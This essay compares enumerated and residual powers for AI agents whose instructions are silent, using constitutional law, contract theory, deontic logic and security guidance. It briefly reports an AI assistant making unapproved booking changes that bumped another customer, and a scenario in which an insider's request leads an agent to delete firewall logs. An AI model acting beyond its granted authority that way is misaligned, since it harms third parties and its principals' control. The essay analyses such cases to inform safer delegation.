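# Enumerated or Residual Powers: What AI Agents May Do When Their Instructions Are Silent

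## Listed powers, general powers and the cases nobody foresaw

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running commands or paying bills, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Principals have to decide what their agents may do before they know what will happen. Drafters of constitutions face the same problem and have two standard solutions. They can list a government's powers and withhold everything else, or grant power in general terms and list the exceptions.

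James Wilson, a Pennsylvania delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution, compared the two methods in his *Address to the People of Philadelphia*, a speech he gave in the State House yard on 6 October 1787. He said the people of each state had given their representatives every right they did not expressly hold back, so "everything which is not reserved, is given". Congress would have only what the new Constitution positively granted, so "every thing which is not given, is reserved". The difference matters when a constitution does not address a question. Wilson said a state assembly's jurisdiction is then "efficient and complete", while Congress has none.

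Wilson used the distinction to answer the complaint that the new Constitution had no bill of rights. He argued that a Congress with no power over the press needs no clause forbidding it to censor. Such a clause might even do harm, because readers could infer from it that Congress otherwise had some power over the press. Any list of permissions can raise the same problem. If a shop owner writes "reorder stock, but do not sign a lease," a reader could wonder whether everything short of a lease is allowed. Almost forty newspapers reprinted the speech, according to *James Wilson's Speech in the Pennsylvania State House Yard*, a modern scholarly edition, and the theory was both widely supported and widely condemned. Courts later read many implied powers into the federal list, but Wilson's formula remains the clearest short statement of the choice.

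### A shop, an agent and a broken freezer

A small example helps define the terms. A shop owner gives a purchasing agent power to read the shop's email, reorder stock on a list, and pay invoices under £500. One morning the agent learns by email that the freezer has failed, £4,000 of stock will spoil, and a repair would cost £300. The owner is on a flight, and the grant of powers doesn't mention repairs.

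An agent's authority is what it may do. The powers in the owner's grant are enumerated powers, which exist only because a founding document or grant lists them. Residual power is authority over everything the document does not mention. The repair is a silent case, meaning that the instructions neither authorise nor forbid acting on it. The grant plainly covers paying a £300 invoice once an engineer has done the work, so the only open question is whether the agent may book the engineer.

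Under default-deny, an agent may not act when its instructions are silent, so this one does nothing about the freezer, though it may still reorder the listed goods after they spoil. Under default-permit, it may act, so it can book the repair. Under default-ask, it must refer the case to its owner, who is on a flight. Default-ask also requires the owner to authorise the agent to ask, which this owner forgot to do, because the agent may read email but not send it.

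An allowlist is a list of permitted actions, and a denylist is a list of forbidden ones. Choosing between them is a separate decision from choosing a default for actions that aren't listed, though people tend to pair allowlists with default-deny and denylists with default-permit. The shop owner wrote an allowlist but didn't set a default.

Implied authority is authority that a grant does not state but that is necessary or incidental to what it does state. The law on human agents uses the idea often, and a lawyer might argue that an agent trusted to keep a shop in stock may also keep the stock frozen. An agent overreaches when it acts outside the authority its principal gave it, whether or not the action does harm. If the owner's rule was default-deny, an agent that orders the repair overreaches even though it saves the shop £3,700.

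An agent's authority is separate from its access, which is what its tools and credentials technically allow it to do. The login that pays a supplier's bill can also pay a freezer engineer's, or a stranger's, and a mailbox password that allows reading will often allow sending. An agent can also have authority without access, as when an owner authorises repairs but forgets to provide a way of paying for them. Restricting an agent's access is one way to enforce limits on its authority, but a principal who checks only the credentials will learn very little about what anybody decided the agent should do.

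### Why better drafting does not remove the gap

If the owner had listed repairs, the instructions would have covered the freezer, but not a product recall or a supplier's bankruptcy. Economists have long treated such gaps as a general feature of agreements, with careless drafting as only one of their causes.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on the distinction between specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover every use of an asset that the contract leaves out. Listing rights takes effort, and past some point it is cheaper for one party to buy all the residual rights than to keep adding clauses. They define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes a second print run profitable.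 The contract doesn't provide for a second run, so whoever owns the presses decides whether to print it.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the economist's account of gaps also applies to AI systems. The paper is about reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour during training. A reward function defines what a system should pursue, while a grant defines what it may do, but somebody has to write both before knowing the circumstances, so the reasons for gaps carry over. People cannot think of every contingency, and thinking of more of them takes effort that may not be worth it. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly or impossible to verify afterwards. Leaving a gap is sometimes sensible, because the parties expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. A contract can also look complete and still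 fail. In the paper's example, someone promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, and then a hurricane wipes out the crop. The paper concludes that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Broader wording helps up to a point. "Keep the premises in working order" would cover the freezer, but it leaves unclear whether the agent may replace the freezer or rewire the shop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar problem, in which a robot's designers reward it only for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human mover with an equally bare contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the terms that the contract omits. The designers could instead tell the robot to disturb its surroundings as little as possible. But the boxes may hold medical equipment that trauma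 patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those same patients. A general clause therefore creates a new gap in the instructions, because the drafter hasn't specified what the clause covers.

Software can also narrow the gap between written rules and unforeseen cases. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine, a program that checks each of an agent's actions against written rules before the action takes effect. An administrator can forbid agents to read a whole class of data, such as protected health information. The ban then extends to new record types, but only once someone files them under that class.

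A language model can draft a thousand contingencies for a small shop in minutes, which weakens the argument from drafting costs, though the owner still has to read and approve the result. An older argument does not depend on those costs. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, held that nobody can list all conceivable acts, because new kinds of act appear as human skills and institutions change. His example is that a man could not get drunk before people discovered how to distil alcohol. The example overlooks fermented drinks such as beer, but the argument still holds, and it applies with some force to agents whose tools change every few months.

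### Who holds what the grant leaves out

If no document can cover everything, someone must have the power to decide what it leaves out. Grossman and Hart write that where a contract does not fix how the parties will make a choice, there must be "some implicit or explicit default" that lets one of them make it. A principal who writes no default therefore still has one. In the printer's case, it comes from ownership of the press. For an AI agent with working credentials, it comes in practice from how the agent's developer trained it to act when its instructions don't cover a case, which the owner may never have considered.

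In a federation, powers not listed for one government belong to another. The United States and Australia leave them to the states, while Canada and India leave them to the national parliament. In each case a second legislature, with its own officials and money, can act where the first may not. Wilson could tell the crowd that Congress would have no power over some matter without implying that it would go unattended, because Pennsylvania had its own assembly.

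In a federation, default-deny moves a decision to someone else, but the shop has no assembly to take it up. If the agent has no authority over repairs, that authority stays with the owner, who can't use it until the plane lands. Default-deny may therefore only postpone the decision while the frozen goods spoil. This weakens the analogy between constitutions and AI agents where defenders of enumerated powers would most like to rely on it. Some of the harm is avoidable, since most principals are reachable most of the time and an owner can name a deputy before boarding. But then the arrangement is tolerable because of the deputy, and the owner has to remember to appoint one.

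The economics of ownership also needs correcting before we can apply it here, because Grossman and Hart's model assumes that the parties can bargain at no cost once the unforeseen event has happened. If a second run is worth more than it costs, the publisher and the printer will agree to it whoever owns the press. Ownership affects how they split the gain, and therefore how much each was willing to invest beforehand, but not whether the books get printed. A shop owner on a flight cannot bargain, so the default determines whether the shop spends £300 or loses £4,000 of stock.

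Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw attention to the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the practical ability to carry a decision out. The distinction fits the morning well, since the owner has formal authority over repairs but cannot exercise it, while the agent has a payment login and a mailbox but no clear right to use them for repairs. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal's presence also has a drawback, because an agent who expects a well-informed superior to step in has less reason to find things out. That result concerns human agents with interests of their own, and it is unclear how much of it applies to software.

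### Permission, silence and closure rules

Nobody forbade the repair, but it does not logically follow that the agent may order it. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, shows why.

Von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if it is also subject to a rule, which means roughly that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it, or that the permission follows logically from the authority's other rules. On this account, weak permission is not a norm. The authority has simply issued no ban, perhaps because the question never came up.

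The distinction can be stated a little more exactly. Let S be the set of everything that follows from the owner's instructions.

- An act is weakly permitted when "this act is forbidden" is not in S.
- An act is strongly permitted when "this act is permitted" is in S (and S does not contradict itself).
- A case is silent when S contains neither sentence.

Booking the engineer is weakly but not strongly permitted. The same is true of every other act the owner never thought about, including many the owner would have forbidden.

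The legal maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted does not fill the gap by itself. *Mind the (legal) gap* (Barca, 2020) reconstructs the argument for this, which the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made in *Normative Systems* (1971). If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the maxim is true by definition, since it means only that what is not forbidden is not forbidden. If it means strongly permitted, the maxim is a substantive claim, and it is false wherever S contains a silent case. It becomes true only when somebody adds a rule that permits everything the other rules do not forbid. Such a rule is a closure rule, meaning one that gives a status to every act the rest of the system leaves out. Whether a given system contains one is a factual question about what its drafters did.

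The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, by contrast, denied that law can be silent, though he accepted that it can be vague and that its reasons can conflict. He held that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted by definition, so a judge must dismiss a claim that no law supports. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, replies that a tautology cannot decide a case. If judges do have a duty to dismiss such claims, it must come from a source within the legal system rather than from the definition of "permitted".

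Barca also sets out a more practical objection from Manuel Atienza and Juan Ruiz Manero. They see no difference in practice between an act that a rule permits and an act that no rule mentions, since a defendant wins either way. They may well be right about courts, but their argument depends on the judge's duty to dismiss, which Ruiz Manero himself treats as a norm that legal systems in our culture happen to contain. A shop owner's short grant contains no such norm. When the owner lands and finds the engineer's bill, the owner can truthfully object that nobody allowed the repair, and the agent's developer can truthfully reply that nobody forbade it.

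So somebody has to write the closure rule. In Joshi and colleagues' prototype policy engine, it is a single setting, and the engine blocks any action that no rule permits. The engine returns one verdict for an action that a rule prohibits and another, "default-deny", for an action that no rule covers or when there is an error or timeout. An owner reading the log can tell whether somebody chose to prohibit an action or nobody considered it, and can add a line about repairs.

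Default-permit and default-deny are both closure rules, but only default-deny, stated without restriction, can be impossible to obey. Von Wright showed that default-permit causes no logical trouble. It can permit both doing a thing and leaving it undone without contradiction, and it needs no list of possible acts. Under default-deny, everything not permitted is forbidden. The owner's grant permits neither booking the engineer nor leaving the freezer broken, so the agent breaks the rule whatever it does. The only way to avoid this would be a list that permits, for every possible result, either bringing it about or leaving it alone, and no such list can exist.

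One repair is to apply the rule only to actions, so that an act is forbidden unless some rule permits it. It follows logically that not doing the act is permitted. Default-deny for AI agents has to take this narrower form, so it always permits an agent to do nothing when its instructions don't cover the case. An agent that follows this rule and does nothing while £4,000 of food thaws has stayed within its authority.

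## The case for acting only on granted authority

Default-deny needs a good defence because it can require an agent to let £4,000 of food thaw. The arguments for it concern how mistakes are discovered, where a delegate's authority comes from, and what happens to a list of bans as agents improve. Each argument faces a serious objection, and some of the replies only partly succeed.

### Gaps that refuse and gaps that permit

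Computer security adopted default-deny early. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle "fail-safe defaults" and traced it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and list the conditions for granting it. They argued that the designers of any large system will give some of its parts too little thought. If the designers forget to permit something legitimate, a user is refused access and complains, but if they forget to forbid something harmful, the system allows it and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake in normal use.

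When an agent's instructions lack a ban, the principal may discover the gap only after the agent has acted. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo the change, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency. The user had asked for a class but had not explicitly approved that way of getting one. If the assistant had refused, the user would have missed a class at most.

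Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, put "Default Permit" first. Early network managers secured an internet connection by switching off three risky services and letting everything else through. Whenever someone found a new weakness, the managers had to decide whether to block it before an attacker used it. Ranum later persuaded an online banking client to do the opposite. The client's system compared each request with a complete list of correctly formed web addresses and diverted everything else to a locked-down server. Ranum reports that the site held up well, though this is one consultant's account of one site. The method would make sense because nobody had to guess what the next attack would look like.

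Saltzer and Schroeder called a mistaken refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". This assumes that someone is there to notice and that waiting does little harm. Both are usually true for a clerk at a terminal but may be false for an agent working overnight. The same paper counts stopping an authorised user from using information as a security violation, so it does not treat loss of access as harmless. A defender of default-deny can reply that a refusal usually leaves the decision open. The principal can add a line to the grant and run the task again, whereas the customer who lost a place on the waiting list depends on the gym to restore it. But a refusal can also do permanent damage, as when £4,000 of frozen food thaws because the agent did not act. Refusals are therefore the better kind of mistake when waiting does little damage, and Saltzer and Schroeder claimed no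 more than that for their principles, which they said "serve best as warnings".

An allowlist can also fail by permitting too much. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that incomplete or outdated allow lists can give agents access that nobody intended. One of its examples is a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An entry that is too broad, or left over from an old job, can permit unintended actions without anyone noticing, just as a missing ban can. Default-deny therefore protects a principal who forgot to write something down, but not one who wrote a careless entry.

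### Holding a power on someone else's behalf

In August 1993 Somerset County Council voted by 26 to 22 to ban deer hunting with hounds on Over Stowey Customs Common, which it owned. Most of the councillors who voted for the ban thought hunting cruel, according to Casemine's summary of the resulting case, *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*. A private landowner could have banned the hunt for that reason or for none, but Mr Justice Laws quashed the council's ban. He held that the relevant statute required an objective judgment about managing the land, which excluded moral considerations (Tan, 1994, *Ethics not a basis for local authority to ban hunting*).

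The legal commentary *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (Public Law for Everyone, 2013) quotes the rule behind the decision. Individuals "may do anything … which the law does not prohibit", but whatever a public body does "must be justified by positive law". The Court of Appeal dismissed the council's appeal.

An agent with a payment login is in a similar position to the council. Owning the common let the council exclude the hunt, but did not authorise it to do so for any reason it liked. The rule makes sense for anyone who holds powers on behalf of others. People who act for themselves, with their own money, need only ask whether anything forbids what they want to do, but a delegate spends someone else's money in someone else's name, so it must first ask who gave it the power.

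Some lawyers think the rule is too strict even for governments. Bruce Harris, a legal scholar, has argued since 1992 that a government may do some things simply because any person may, such as distributing information or making contracts. Harris calls this a "third source" of authority, alongside statute and the royal prerogative (the powers the Crown holds without a grant from Parliament). The government still may not break the law or interfere with anyone's legal rights, and it cannot rely on the third source where a statute already covers the field. Public Law for Everyone finds this argument compelling, and would require positive authority only for acts that would otherwise be unlawful or would interfere with existing rights.

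The UK Supreme Court touched on the dispute in 2013, in a case about the government's criteria for deciding which colleges could sponsor foreign students. Lord Sumption, with three colleagues, accepted that the Crown has some general administrative powers of this kind, but he doubted that its governmental acts are comparable to a private person's. Lord Carnwath was much more sceptical. Neither had to settle the matter, because both found the necessary power in the immigration statute.

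Harris's argument suggests a sensible limit on default-deny. An owner shouldn't have to authorise an agent to add up figures or look at a public timetable. But the example of contracts doesn't carry over well to agents, because a government that makes a contract binds itself, while a purchasing agent that books an engineer binds the shop owner. So even on Harris's view, the repair probably needs a grant of authority.

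*Fewings* also shows that requiring a grant does not settle how broadly to read it. The statute concerned "the benefit, improvement or development" of the council's area, and one of the three appeal judges thought those words broad enough to include the welfare of deer.

### Authority that grows with ability

Let C be the set of acts an agent can perform, F the set its principal has forbidden, and G the set its principal has granted.

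- Under default-permit, the agent's authority is everything in C that is not in F.
- Under default-deny, its authority is everything in both C and G.

A better model or a new tool enlarges C. Under default-permit, the agent may use each new ability at once unless an old ban covers it, whereas default-deny allows this only if the existing grant already describes the ability. For example, the shop owner might have written a few bans for an agent that could draft emails and fill in order forms. If a later model can negotiate a line of credit, default-permit allows it to take on debt, even though the owner has decided nothing about credit.

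An agent's set of possible acts can grow even if its model stays the same. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) report that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, had roughly 50 public servers at its launch in November 2024, and that its developers and users reported more than 10,000 by December 2025. A list of bans written at launch could hardly have anticipated everything those servers would offer. Wei and Xiong add that a tool's operator can change what the tool does without changing how an agent calls it.

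A more capable agent may deserve more authority, but skill at negotiating credit is poor evidence of whether this owner wants to borrow. The six agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back. An agent can gain authority this way as it improves, but only when someone decides that it should.

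A harder problem is that default-deny slows the growth of authority but doesn't stop it, because grants written in general terms grow too. "Reorder stock" covers a routine order today, and might cover a three-year supply contract once the agent can negotiate one. Limits on amounts and durations help. Principals also widen grants themselves, sometimes in steps so small that nobody ever decides on the total, as Joshi and colleagues report of financial firms.

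Acting only on granted authority also rules out more useful work as agents improve. Forbidding a repair makes no difference if the agent could not have arranged one, but a competent agent with an old grant will refuse to do many useful things. The principal can fix this only by repeatedly revising the grant, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Bans that miss their target

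Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists for AI agents did not fully block what they were meant to block. Ranum explained why such lists fall short by pointing to the number of threats they have to cover. A typical antivirus package in 2005 recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed. Writing an allowlist requires knowing what a business needs, which is easier than keeping a denylist up to date with everything that could harm it.

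A principal could ban results instead of methods, for instance by forbidding an agent to disclose customer data by any means. In principle, that closes many gaps. But something then has to judge whether each action would have the forbidden result, and a simple filter that matches commands against a list can't do that. A denylist with gaps may still stop ordinary mistakes, so the finding is a reason not to rely on a denylist alone. The finding also doesn't show how well allowlists perform, and an allowlist with one very broad entry may be no better.

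### How to write a grant

Executives often told Ranum that they could not list every program their companies relied on. Ranum replied that a chief technology officer ought to have at least a vague idea of what the company's technology is doing. His answer is fair for installed programs, but agents choose their methods after they receive the task. The usual advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. Wei and Xiong object that this assumes someone knows those permissions in advance. In their example, one plan for writing a report uses approved records on the company's own machines, and another sends the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions fitted exactly to the second plan would still be excessive, because the first plan produces the report without disclosing the records.

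Wei and Xiong propose granting effects in place of tools. The principal may not know which tools an agent will call, but does know which results are acceptable. The grant states what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. Permission to use an email tool covers any message to anyone, while permission to send this week's order to the dairy covers one message. The shop owner could write:

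- **Task:** keep the listed goods in stock this week.
- **Read:** the shop's mailbox.
- **Disclose:** the details of each order, to the supplier concerned.
- **Spend:** up to £500 per invoice and £2,000 altogether, including spending by any other agent that helps with the task.
- **End:** midnight on Sunday, or earlier if the owner revokes the grant.

Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on usability favours grants of this kind. They warned that people make mistakes when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language. Shop owners think more readily about suppliers and pounds than about software interfaces.

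*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives an example where the difference matters. A user wants an agent to pay bills the day before they are due, so the agent needs to be able to move money, which also lets it put the money into a risky venture. Asking the user about every new permission works only if requests are rare, because people start to approve frequent requests without thinking. A grant of effects could instead limit payments to named billers, to the amount on each bill, and to the day before it is due.

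An expiry date removes authority that everyone has forgotten about. The agencies advise limiting permissions to the exact resources, operations and times that a job needs, and using credentials that expire when the job is finished. Bucci and colleagues note that a grant has to last long enough for the agent to be useful without repeated renewals, but a long one leaves more time for misuse. Wei and Xiong observe that ending an agent's right to read a document does not recall information that the agent has already passed on.

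Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, so a grant also needs a rule for delegation. The usual rule is that delegation can only narrow authority. Each agent may pass on only powers that lie within its own grant, so the last agent can't hold a power the owner never gave, however long the chain. In the scheme Bucci and colleagues describe, each link can also be revoked separately and leaves its own record, so the owner can trace a bad purchase back through the chain.

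Narrowing each link is not enough when a limit applies to the whole task. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two. The £2,000 in the shop's grant therefore has to be a budget shared by all the agents, and the software has to reserve the money before an agent spends it.

Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding delegation altogether backfires, because a delegate who needs help will share a password or relay requests for someone else. Sharing the password usually exposes more than the single permission the helper needed, and with either workaround the records no longer show who did what. This argument is based on experience, not measurements, but it is plausible. The agencies would also allow delegation, but only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

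These proposals are more developed as designs than as software. Wei and Xiong say they have not yet measured how their model works in practice, and none of the 55 recent systems they examined covers all of its parts. The owner can write the five lines above in a few minutes, but enforcing them is harder. Wei and Xiong describe how an instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Although each step verifies something, none enforces the original restriction to one summary, sent to Alice.

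### What the security agencies advise

The six agencies' May 2026 guidance is close to default-deny with a duty to ask. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. A human must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are.

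One of the agencies' scenarios shows the advantage of a narrow grant. An organisation gives an agent write access to its whole file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If the organisation had granted write access only where patches go, the deletion would have failed even though nobody had thought to ban it.

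The scenarios are invented, and they all concern agents with too much authority or too little supervision, rather than agents that let something go wrong by holding back. The agencies openly advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refusal usually does little harm in such tasks, so the advice is easier to accept there than it would be for an agent in sole charge of a shop.

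### Adding bans to a limited grant

The agencies recommend that an organisation have deny lists and explicit "do-not-do" rules as well as an approved list of tools. Wilson's objection to a clause protecting the press also applies to this combination.

Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 84, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that a bill of rights would list exceptions to powers the Constitution did not grant, and so provide "a colorable pretext to claim more than were granted". An official who wanted to regulate the press could argue that the power to do so must exist, because otherwise there would be no reason to forbid its abuse.

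An opponent of the Constitution writing as Brutus had already found a weakness in this argument. The proposed text itself prohibited titles of nobility, for example, although it never gave Congress the power to grant them. Either a needless ban implies a power, in which case the drafters had already made that mistake, or it doesn't, and a bill of rights would do no harm.

James Madison took the worry seriously but thought careful wording could address it. In 1789 he proposed a clause saying that the listed rights should not diminish other rights or "enlarge the powers delegated by the constitution". Readers were to treat the bans as actual limits on those powers, or "as inserted merely for greater caution". The Ninth Amendment, ratified in 1791, kept the part about rights. It says that nobody may read a list of some rights as denying or belittling the other rights that the people keep.

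Madison's draft is the better model for instructions to an agent, because it also rules out the inference that worried Hamilton. In a policy engine like that of Joshi and colleagues, set to default-deny, only a permission can authorise an action, so an unnecessary ban changes nothing. But a language model has to interpret instructions written in English, and might draw the inference. The owner can add Madison's clause in plain words: "These bans limit the powers listed above and do not add to them. If an action is on neither list, you may not take it."

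With that clause in place, a denylist can make exceptions within the grant, such as a supplier the agent must not order from. It can also provide a second barrier if an allowlist entry is broader than the owner realised. The agencies' warning about faulty allowlists is a good reason to have that barrier.

The owner still has to say whether the list of permissions or the list of bans prevails when they conflict. In the command-running agents that Chen and Lin describe, bans prevail, and the user or another model decides on any command that is on neither list. Joshi and colleagues let the drafter rank individual rules. In their example, a permission for agents with a credential from the compliance authority overrides a general ban on exporting regulated data. That flexibility suits a large organisation with several rule-makers. A shop owner is probably better off letting bans prevail, since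 a drafting mistake will then more often lead to a refusal.

### The freezer under default-deny

Under the owner's original grant, the agent may pay a £300 invoice but may not book the engineer. The owner loses £4,000 of stock as a result, but the restriction also protects the owner from fraud. The agent learned of the breakdown from an email, and anyone can email the shop. If a report of an emergency were enough to authorise a repair, a stranger with a plausible story could spend the owner's money. The agencies warn about malicious instructions in emails that agents read, and in Wei and Xiong's model, data cannot widen authority. Under that rule, an email can help an agent decide how to use a power it already has, but can't give it a new one.

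The protection is only partial, because the agent is already authorised to pay invoices under £500 and a fraudster could send a false one. Also, no one learns of the refusal until the food has thawed.

The owner could have written a better grant: "If equipment fails and stock is at risk, book the firm that normally services it, spend no more than £400, and message me and my deputy immediately." An agent under default-deny would then have booked the engineer and saved the shop £3,700. Naming the usual firm prevents a stranger's email from directing the money elsewhere, and the grant also gives the agent permission to send a message. If the owner never writes that instruction, the stock spoils, and a consistent defender of default-deny has to say that the agent was right to let it spoil.

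## The case for general authority with listed limits

A defender of default-permit can start with the spoiled stock. The owner didn't think about the freezer, and under default-deny that oversight had the same effect as a decision to let £4,000 of food thaw rather than give up control over a £300 repair. Under default-permit, the agent has general authority and the owner lists only the exceptions.

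The case for general authority with listed limits rests on four claims: that doing nothing also has downsides, that dangers are easier to list than useful acts, that an agent should share its principal's freedom to do whatever the law allows, and that strict grants of authority tend to loosen. The claim about doing nothing is the strongest, and the claim about shared freedom is the weakest.

### The cost of doing nothing

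The English philosopher John Locke made the classic argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Strictly following the law can do harm, he wrote, as when stopping a fire requires pulling down an innocent man's house. Legislatures are not always in session, are too large to act quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. Locke therefore thought a ruler needed a power, which he called prerogative, "to act according to discretion, for the public good", even where the law prescribed nothing. His reasons also apply well to the shop, since an owner on a flight is as hard to consult as a legislature in recess, and could not have weighed the cost of a breakdown the owner never thought of.

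Locke's prerogative goes further than default-permit, because it lets the ruler act without the law "and sometimes even against it". Pulling down a man's house, for example, would ordinarily be illegal. Default-permit covers only cases the instructions don't address, and its defenders should not adopt the rest of Locke's doctrine. If an agent could override written bans whenever it judged an emergency serious enough, the owner's list would provide very little protection.

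A freezer failure shows how quickly inaction can become harmful. In January 2021, a freezer compressor failed at about 2 a.m. in a hospital in Ukiah, California, and the alarm failed too, according to KQED's *Ukiah Hospital Scrambles to Find Patients Before Freezer Failure Ruins 830 Vaccines*. Nobody noticed until about 11:45, when the staff had just over two hours to use 830 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Freezer Malfunction Forces Emergency Use of Vaccine* (2021) reports that they managed it by sending about 200 doses to the county and 70 to nursing facilities, and giving most of the rest at four clinics. The hospital's medical officer said the clinics followed the state's guidelines on who should come first. The staff thus improvised the distribution but kept to an existing rule about priority, which is roughly what a defender of default-permit wants from an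 agent.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to notice a mistaken refusal quickly, but when inaction causes the harm, there may be no one to complain. For example, the failed freezer in Ukiah went unnoticed for almost ten hours.

### Orders that no longer fit

Armies have long had to deal with orders that events make outdated. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces its approach partly to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, who held that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. Under this approach, called mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, a statement known as the commander's intent. Subordinates choose the methods, and if their orders stop fitting the situation, they must find another way to achieve the intent.

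Under the manual, a subordinate with enough time should try to reach the commander and recommend a course of action. One who can't get through, or who would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, must depart from the orders and report when able. A subordinate who is unsure whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. The shop's agent would therefore message the owner, wait for a reply as long as the food would keep, and book the engineer if none came.

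The manual's best illustration is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. The highest German estimates of their numbers were ten times the true figure. But the Army chose this example to teach initiative, so it doesn't show how often initiative goes wrong.

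Mission command goes further than default-permit because subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use their initiative. Default-permit by itself allows an agent to book the freezer engineer, but it also allows the agent to do nothing, in which case the food might spoil. An owner who wants the stock saved has to add a duty to act.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies the same doctrine to AI-enabled military systems. In its imagined mission, a commander states the purpose, how much risk to accept and which events to report, and leaves the details to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The scenario shows how to write such orders, but it is not evidence that a machine would follow them well.

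The main objection is that mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, which soldiers build by training together. Commanders delegate according to what they know of a subordinate's ability, and keep some decisions for themselves. An agent that has just received two sentences from a shop owner has no such history with them. It may know far more than the owner about freezers but not know that the owner planned to scrap this one on Friday. A mistaken tendency in a widely used model can also recur in thousands of shops, while one officer's mistake mostly affects one unit.

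Armies don't always practise the doctrine either. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of its training command, admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* points out that in Iraq and Afghanistan huge staffs and detailed orders governed units as small as platoons. Perhaps commanders who can watch and talk to their subordinates find it hard to leave them alone. This suggests the argument for discretion is strongest when the principal is out of reach, as the owner was.

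### Whether dangers are easier to list

The US Army's field regulations of 1905, which *ADP 6-0* quotes, said an order should cover whatever lies "beyond the independent authority of the subordinate" and leave out the rest. This keeps instructions short if the exceptions are few, and a shop owner could well feel that they are. The owner might fear large debts, lost records and leaked customer details, but could never list every useful thing an agent might do in a week.

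Ranum made the opposite claim, that the programs useful to a business are far fewer than the threats it faces. Both claims can be true because they count different things. Ranum counted programs and individual methods of attack. If we count individual actions and kinds of harm instead, the list of useful things becomes endless and the list of dangers shrinks to a few lines.

The choice between the two lists therefore depends more on the agent's job than on any general fact about dangers. An owner can finish an allowlist in minutes if the agent only reorders listed goods. But if the agent is to look after the shop for a week, nobody can list the useful acts in advance, and the owner can realistically hope to finish only a list of results to avoid.

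Short lists of harms have a weakness too, because people can fail to foresee a kind of harm as easily as a method of causing it. English law on intercepting messages is an example. A 1710 statute banned postal officials from opening letters, and Parliament passed similar bans for telegrams in the nineteenth century, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Malone v. The United Kingdom* (1984). In 1880 a court held that a telephone conversation counted as a telegraphic communication, which extended the old bans to a new technology.

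They still didn't protect James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, who learned in 1978 that the police had listened to one of his calls. Malone sued, but the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found that after two and a half centuries of listing dangers, English law had no prohibition that covered the tap. Post Office staff had recorded the call on their own premises, so nobody had trespassed. The law recognised no property in words sent down a telephone line, no general right of privacy, and no duty of confidence between the Post Office and its customers. The bans on interception had exceptions for officials acting under a minister's warrant.

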